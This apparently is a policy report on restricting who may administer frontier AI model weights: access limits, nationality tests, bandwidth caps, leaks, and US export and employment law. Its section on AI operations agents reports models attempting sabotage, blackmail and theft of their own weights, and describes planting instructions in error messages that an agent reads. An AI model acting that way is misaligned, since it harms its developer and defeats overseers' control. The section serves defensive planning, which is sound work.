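| Storage and cluster administrators | 30 | 10 |
| Deployment engineers | 20 | 10 |
| Key custodians | 5 | 5 |
| Identity administrators | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 30 |

Thirty people is near the upper end of what the stricter experts told RAND they wanted, and two-thirds of the group are needed only for round-the-clock coverage. Tarn could get below 20 by keeping engineers on call at night, but repairs would take longer. At the average pay used in the staffing calculation, the 30 people would earn about $3.5 million a year, a small amount for a company that trains frontier models, and most of them would already work for Tarn.

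Suppose the storage system starts returning damaged data. One screened administrator proposes a repair, and the other reads the commands before approving them. If neither understands the fault, they can call the colleague who designed the system, a Canadian citizen in Toronto, who can give advice without seeing the servers. But if he sends them a long script and they run it without understanding it, they have the same weakness as Microsoft's digital escorts.

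Tarn also has to let the rest of its staff improve the software. A researcher in London writes a program that makes the model answer faster but has to load the weights to work. The deployment engineers first test it on a small model not worth stealing. They then read the code, block the program from contacting other networks and install it themselves. A hidden flaw could still get past them, so the nationality of the 30 people does not guarantee that the code they install is safe.

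### Researchers need to use the weights

A cloud administrator can maintain a server full of missile drawings without looking at them. An AI researcher works on the model itself, so her employer has to give her some way to use the weights. An interface may be enough, or she may need direct access to them.

Researchers can probably do many tasks without possessing the weights file. For example, they can check whether a model gives dangerous advice by reading its answers, or improve its legal writing by training it on more examples and comparing the results.

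Other work is harder to fit into an interface. Someone who studies how a model reaches its answers may want to inspect millions of individual weights and try experiments that nobody anticipated. Someone developing a new training method has to write code that changes the weights directly. An interface that runs any code researchers like would let a dishonest one write a program that copies the weights, but one that permits only a short list of approved operations may block useful research.

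RAND recommends that code with access to the weights offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside software as possible. This is easier for a finished model serving customers than for one in training, because training code changes often. Tarn would probably have to make exceptions for a few researchers and add them to the restricted group, so its total of zero researchers is optimistic.

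### No outside customer holds the keys

In a government region, the cloud company and its customer have different interests and can check each other. A contractor that keeps its own master key can refuse a request from AWS, and an agency with Customer Lockbox can reject a Microsoft engineer's request. An AI developer that protects its own weights is both the operator and the customer, so the administrators, the key custodians and the researchers who want faster access all work for the same chief executive.

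This makes exceptions easier to get. Suppose Tarn is about to release a model and a foreign engineer is the only person who can fix a last-minute fault. In GovCloud, AWS would break its contract if it let him log in. At Tarn, a manager could suspend the rule for an evening, and no customer would have the right to object.

Tarn could reproduce some of the separation inside the company. The key custodians could report to a security chief who is not responsible for meeting the release date, and the company could require one of them to approve each new use of the key. RAND includes a similar measure at SL4, where the security team must have the power to refuse to compromise security for other stakeholders. Tarn could also ask an outside firm to hold one of the two keys needed to open the file. But if that firm lost its key or refused to cooperate, Tarn might be unable to run its model, so it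 would need a backup that did not restore its sole control.

Outside assessors check government regions, and a region can lose its authorisation if it breaks the rules. A developer that sets its own staffing rule faces no equivalent penalty unless a contract or law requires it to follow that rule.

### A few large files are easier to confine

A developer has an easier task than a cloud company in one respect. It knows which files it wants to protect, and they are so large that copying them takes time, whereas AWS has to protect every file its GovCloud customers upload and cannot see which ones matter.

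Someone could copy Tarn's two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If hardware limited the connection to 10 megabits a second, the copy would take more than 18 days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. A compressed, less accurate version a quarter of the size would take less than five days at that speed.

Such a limit can still leave enough bandwidth for customers, because text takes up little data. A connection of 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 200,000 English words a second, enough for about 4,000 people receiving 50 words a second each. A popular service would need many of these connections, and each one is another route by which the weights could leave. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some considered it very useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

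The limit also doesn't help if a complete copy of the weights already exists elsewhere. RAND counts one or arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with outside researchers, and Mistral blamed a 2024 leak on an employee of one of its early customers. Stricter rules for either company's administrators would not have stopped these leaks.

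The ideas behind a model are much harder to confine than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that a developer can keep weights on secured servers, while its techniques exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A researcher can explain an important training method over lunch. The report suggests dividing knowledge among teams so that fewer people understand the whole. At the highest levels, it adds government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. These measures would affect far more people than Tarn's 30.

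A company need not protect its weights and its techniques equally strictly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its techniques because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. With a similar split, Tarn could restrict its administrators without placing the same limits on its researchers.

### How many researchers come from abroad?

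Nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers come from China, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited by AI Frontiers. MacroPolo classified researchers by where they took their first degree, so its figures are only a rough guide to origin and do not show citizenship.

Among top-tier researchers at US institutions, MacroPolo traced 38% to China and 37% to the United States, which leaves about a quarter from other countries. These figures are based on authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and include university researchers, so the mix at a frontier company today may be different.

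If the same shares applied to Tarn, about 88 of its 140 researchers would have taken their first degree abroad. A US-person rule would exclude fewer than 88, because some have since become citizens or permanent residents. A citizen-only rule would also exclude the permanent residents. Either rule could seriously damage the company's research, especially if competitors continued to hire freely.

The effect on administration would be much smaller. Tarn needs 30 people from a large profession, and AWS and Microsoft already find screened staff for similar work. However, these figures do not show how many administrators at AI companies come from abroad, and a small developer's only expert on a critical system might not qualify.

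### A theft that the restriction would have missed

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer and Chinese citizen, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied information about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates its AI supercomputers into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. While still working at Google, he was also involved with technology companies in China.

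The Ding case shows that an insider can steal valuable AI secrets and that foreign interests can provide a motive. Ding took technical documents that he could read as part of his job, not model weights, so a US-person rule limited to the people who administer weights would not have covered him. Extending it to all engineers would have excluded him only if he was not a US person. Better monitoring of what employees copied from Google's internal documents would have addressed his method, whatever the employee's nationality.

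### AI agents that do operations work

Developers and cloud companies can now give some operations work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do and then run commands themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that Pentagon staff can create agents on the department's GenAI.mil platform and let them work with data at IL5. An agent has no citizenship, relatives or criminal record, so an employer cannot use the checks in a Tier 3 investigation to decide whether to trust it.

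Pistillo and colleagues found that most insider-risk rules refer to a "person" or to "personnel" and so may not cover AI agents. In experiments, models have attempted sabotage, blackmail and the theft of their own weights. The memo adds that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it does not necessarily predict what a model will do in ordinary use.

At Tarn, a cluster administrator might let an agent restart failed servers overnight, which requires a login with some of her permissions. If an unscreened engineer writes the agent's instructions, he can influence the restricted servers through that login without accessing them himself. An outsider might do the same by planting instructions in an error message that the agent will read. The agent resembles a digital escort, except that it works much faster and cannot explain afterwards what it understood.

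Tarn could limit the agent to a short list of commands, none of which can copy the weights or change anyone's access. It could put everyone who writes the agent's instructions on the restricted list. It should not count the agent as one of the two people who must approve a sensitive command. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and being ready to withdraw their access.

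An AI agent that looks after an AI company's servers may be running on the same weights it helps to protect, so it could try to steal a copy of itself. Human administrators do not pose this danger, and a rule about the nationality of Tarn's staff would not affect whether the agent succeeded.

### The case for restricting a small group

A foreign intelligence service that wants Tarn's weights would do best to recruit one of the 30 people who can access them. Requiring all 30 to be US persons working in the United States makes them harder to coerce.

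Because the rule covers only 30 people, Tarn can interview them carefully, monitor their work and pay them enough to stay, which it could not easily do for 1,200. The researchers keep their jobs, and foreign engineers can still write most of the code. If Tarn later wants to run its own Pentagon service at IL4 or IL5, it will need US persons with government background investigations, and it would already have a team of US persons.

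Supporters can also point out that the people in this group have unusual power, since someone who controls the logins could give a whole team of spies access to the weights. When one dishonest person can do that much harm, even a rough test may be worth using if its drawbacks are small.

### The case against a nationality test

Most of the protection in Tarn's plan comes from reducing access. Suppose 60 of the original 200 people were foreign persons. A nationality test alone would have left 140 people able to take the weights. Reducing access without asking anyone's nationality leaves 30. If the same share of those 30 were foreign persons, adding the test would mean replacing only nine of them. A company that adopted the test first could easily overestimate its security.

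Nationality is also only a rough guide to a person's loyalties and foreign ties. Tarn could ask about foreign contacts, family, money and travel instead, but it could not check the answers as thoroughly as the government can.

Other controls apply to staff of any nationality. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency required two authorised people to approve sensitive tasks and monitored staff for unusual behaviour, Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers. Another nationality rule would not have stopped Snowden, who was a US citizen.

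The test can even weaken security if it removes the person who understands a system best. Tarn's remaining staff might then run his scripts without understanding them, or leave a fault unrepaired. A US-person rule would also suit some developers badly, such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It would exclude many of the people best placed to run DeepMind's systems, even though Britain is a close US ally.

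A location rule would give Tarn much of the same protection against coercion as a nationality test. Tarn could require its 30 administrators to live and work in the United States and still employ the Canadian storage expert, if he were willing to move. A nationality test would also offer protection against pressure through family or loyalty, but investigating each person gives better information about those risks than checking passports. A nationality test might also be illegal, because US employment law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

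## Can an AI developer lawfully reserve jobs for US persons?

An AI developer can probably reserve jobs administering its model weights for US persons, but usually not for US citizens alone. US immigration law forbids most employers from rejecting green-card holders and refugees because they aren't citizens. A cloud company may reject them where a government contract requires citizens, but no published law or regulation appears to require citizenship for staff who administer model weights.

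### Whom the law protects

Section 1324b of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (2020), forbids employers with more than three employees to discriminate against a "protected individual" because of citizenship status in hiring, dismissal or recruitment for a fee. It does not mention how an employer assigns work to existing staff.

Export law uses the same list of protected individuals in its definition of a US person, then adds every other permanent resident. The two groups therefore differ only slightly:

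| Worker | US person? | Protected from citizenship discrimination under section 1324b? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, with or without a second nationality | Yes | Yes |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident who is not yet eligible for citizenship, or recently became eligible | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident who did not apply within six months of becoming eligible | Yes | No |
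| Worker on a temporary visa | No | No |

Only protected individuals can bring a citizenship discrimination claim under section 1324b, and all of them are US persons. A developer that admits all US persons therefore rejects nobody who could bring such a claim. A citizen-only rule would exclude people who could, including refugees and many green-card holders.

A US-person rule still carries some legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin, meaning a person's country of birth or ancestry. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that Title VII does not ban citizenship tests as such, but an employer can't use one to hide discrimination by national origin. Some federal appeals courts read an 1866 civil-rights law, now section 1981, as protecting non-citizens from discrimination by private employers. A rejected visa holder might sue under that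 law, and possibly under state law too.

### The exception for government work

Section 1324b permits citizenship discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires, or that the Attorney General determines to be essential for doing business with a government agency. A private customer's contract does not qualify, so a bank's demand that only citizens look after its data would not give its supplier a legal excuse.

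This exception lets a provider hire only citizens to run a Secret cloud region, because the Pentagon's rules require citizens at IL6. At IL4 and IL5, the rules require only that staff be US persons. If AWS hires only citizens for GovCloud, it therefore needs another legal basis, such as a contract with an agency that requires citizens. It might also fill those posts by reassigning citizens it already employs.

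The exception covers only jobs that are subject to the citizenship requirement. If Tarn AI, the invented company from the previous section, agreed to run its model at IL6, it could reserve the jobs on that system for citizens, but it could not use the contract to reject a green-card holder for a job on its ordinary servers, even though those servers hold the same weights.

Export rules do not by themselves provide this exception. The Department of Justice (2024) tells employers that neither the arms-export rules (ITAR) nor the Commerce Department's export rules (EAR) contain hiring requirements. Both sets of rules restrict what a company may release to a foreign person without authorisation, but the company can still hire that person and seek a licence or assign them other work.

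### Employers that misread the export rules

Employers often misjudge whether they can lawfully reserve jobs for US persons. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) notes that the Justice Department has continued to investigate companies that discriminated because they misunderstood the export rules.

In 2018, the law firm Clifford Chance paid a $132,000 civil penalty for limiting a document-review project involving export-controlled material to US citizens who held no other citizenship. ITAR allowed any US person to see the material, including green-card holders and dual citizens.

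Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 over at least 25 job advertisements. Some limited the job to US citizens, and others also accepted permanent residents but excluded refugees and people granted asylum. An employer can therefore break the law without rejecting anyone, because its advertisement may discourage eligible people from applying.

General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after it required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work, although export law already treated them as US persons. According to the National Law Review, the company had to stop asking for the passports, change its employment practices and train its staff. It also had to separate its export checks from its check that new employees could legally work in the United States. Tarn could ask whether an applicant is a US person, but it should keep that question separate from the work-eligibility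 check and not demand extra documents from permanent residents.

The department also sued the rocket company SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that it discouraged and rejected refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied the allegations and challenged the proceedings in court. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so the case did not establish whether SpaceX had broken the law. But the complaint shows the danger of shortening "US persons" to "citizens and green-card holders", as cloud companies often do in their brochures, because the shorter phrase leaves out both groups.

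These penalties are small for a frontier AI company, but the Department of Justice's fact sheet *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns employers against basing hiring decisions on citizenship or immigration status. A developer that advertises for US persons could therefore be investigated even if it has a good defence.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

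In January 2025, the US government briefly seemed about to control weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, created a new export category, 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The category covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights), and BIS required a licence to export them to any country. It reasoned that a thief could copy the weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

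The category covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. It excluded any closed model less powerful than a model with published weights. A company that adapted a published model could also avoid the control if it did little enough additional training. BIS put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet because it was concerned with where the weights were stored.

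The rule would not necessarily have forced a developer to deny foreign staff access to its weights. According to Mondaq's account, an exemption from deemed-export licences apparently covered some permanent employees. So even if BIS had enforced the rule, Tarn might not have needed to replace a foreign administrator.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The administration formally rescinded it in November 2026 as part of a new rule on advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected effective date. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power in foreign data centres, and the law firms' summaries mention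 no new control on weights.

### The letters to Anthropic

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before releasing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also stopped its foreign employees from using them, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

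A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. For about two weeks, the government had used export controls to restrict foreign employees' access to a frontier model. It never published the first letter, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so other developers could not rely on it as a general rule.

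The legal basis for the letter is open to challenge. Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the department relied partly on a power to block exports that might help foreign military-intelligence services. That power applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign persons from every country. BIS had also advised companies for years that giving remote access to software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

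Even a valid letter of this kind would be a weak basis for a US-citizen-only hiring rule. It would bar the developer from giving foreign persons access to the model without a licence, but green-card holders and refugees are not foreign persons under export law. The developer could also hire a foreign engineer for other work while it waited for the licence.

### When a foreign employee's access is an export

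A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. It needs a licence only if export rules require one for that technology and the country they assign to the person, and no exception applies.

For example, suppose a future rule controlled Tarn's weights. A foreign administrator who restarted a server holding an encrypted copy would probably not receive an export, because he would learn nothing about the weights. If Tarn gave him an unencrypted copy, it would be much harder to argue that Tarn had transferred nothing.

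A model can also create an export problem without anyone accessing its weights. Just Security argues that some answers from a frontier model may contain controlled technology. A foreign employee might receive such an answer while testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon. Tarn could therefore let him maintain the storage system but keep him out of weapons tests.

BIS reviews export licence applications for foreign employees individually. The company submits the employee's CV, and BIS assesses the risk that he will pass the technology to someone else. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending, and BIS can attach conditions if it approves the licence. Existing exceptions cover some technology for people from partner countries but not for Chinese nationals. ITAR is stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

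### Three applicants for one job

Suppose Tarn needs a storage administrator who can read the weights of its strongest model. The table shows how nationality would affect three qualified applicants. Under the two Pentagon contracts, the successful applicant would administer the government system.

| Applicant | No government contract | IL4 or IL5 contract | IL6 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen with a recent green card | Tarn can't reject her for lacking US citizenship | Eligible as a US person | Ineligible |
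| British citizen on a work visa | Tarn can probably reject him under a US-person rule, with some legal risk | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| Citizen of both the United States and France | Tarn can't reject her because of her French citizenship | Eligible | Eligible if she gets a clearance |

The green-card holder needs no export licence, even if the government starts to control weights. Without a government contract, Tarn may prefer an equally qualified citizen, because section 1324b makes an exception for that choice, but it may not refuse to consider green-card holders at all. Under an IL4 or IL5 contract, the green-card holder must also pass the background investigation, so she could still lose the job for reasons unrelated to citizenship.

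The British engineer has no citizenship claim under section 1324b, but rejecting him for being British while hiring visa holders from France would look like national-origin discrimination. If Tarn wants to hire him on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, it must state on the petition whether he needs an export licence for the technology he will use. No published rule now appears to require one specifically for weights, but another letter like Anthropic's could change that after he starts. Under either Pentagon contract, he could work on Tarn's commercial servers but not on the government system.

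Export law treats the US–French citizen like any other US citizen. The Clifford Chance case shows the risk of rejecting her over her second passport. At IL6, government adjudicators may consider her ties to France when deciding on her clearance. If they refuse it, Tarn can keep her out of the job for lacking a clearance the contract requires.

A dual national without US citizenship or a green card would be harder to classify. Suppose an engineer born in Iran later became a Canadian citizen and works in the United States on a visa. The EAR would normally treat a release to him as an export to Canada, while ITAR would treat it as an export to Iran as well. Tarn would need to know which set of rules covered the technology before deciding whether he needed a licence.

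### How a developer could restrict the jobs

A government contract is the clearest existing route to a citizen-only rule. An agency could require in the contract that only citizens administer Tarn's strongest model, including the copies on Tarn's commercial servers. An ordinary contract for a separate government copy would not cover those commercial copies. A law, regulation or executive order could impose the same requirement on every frontier developer, and the Attorney General could make a determination allowing such a rule at a company that works with the government.

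A new export control on weights would help less. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish one through a temporary category called 0Y521, from which developers would learn which models worried the government. Tarn could then deny access to a foreign employee who lacked a required licence. But it still could not reject refugees or green-card holders on that basis.

Tarn could also replace the nationality test with a location rule and vet each administrator according to the harm they could do. Just Security recommends light checks for most staff and the most rigorous for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The checks would cover foreign contacts, financial problems and similar risks. ITAR already lets some foreign companies take a comparable approach by screening employees for substantial contacts with certain countries instead of relying on nationality alone.

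State law can make this vetting difficult. In California, an employer that buys an investigative report on an applicant must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. An investigator may not want to reveal what prompted a suspicion of espionage. Just Security proposes that the government keep such information to itself and give the developer only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress override these state procedures for a narrow group of sensitive AI jobs.

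In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting as one possible form of assistance. The memorandum does not require developers to exclude anyone by nationality.

Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials discussed barring foreign employees at US AI companies from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes that order, number 14409, as a voluntary framework for government testing before release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI development.

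The main bills in Congress do not appear to propose a nationality rule either. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. A discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years. California's rules on background reports cover employers in general, so they would probably still apply if Congress passed the draft.
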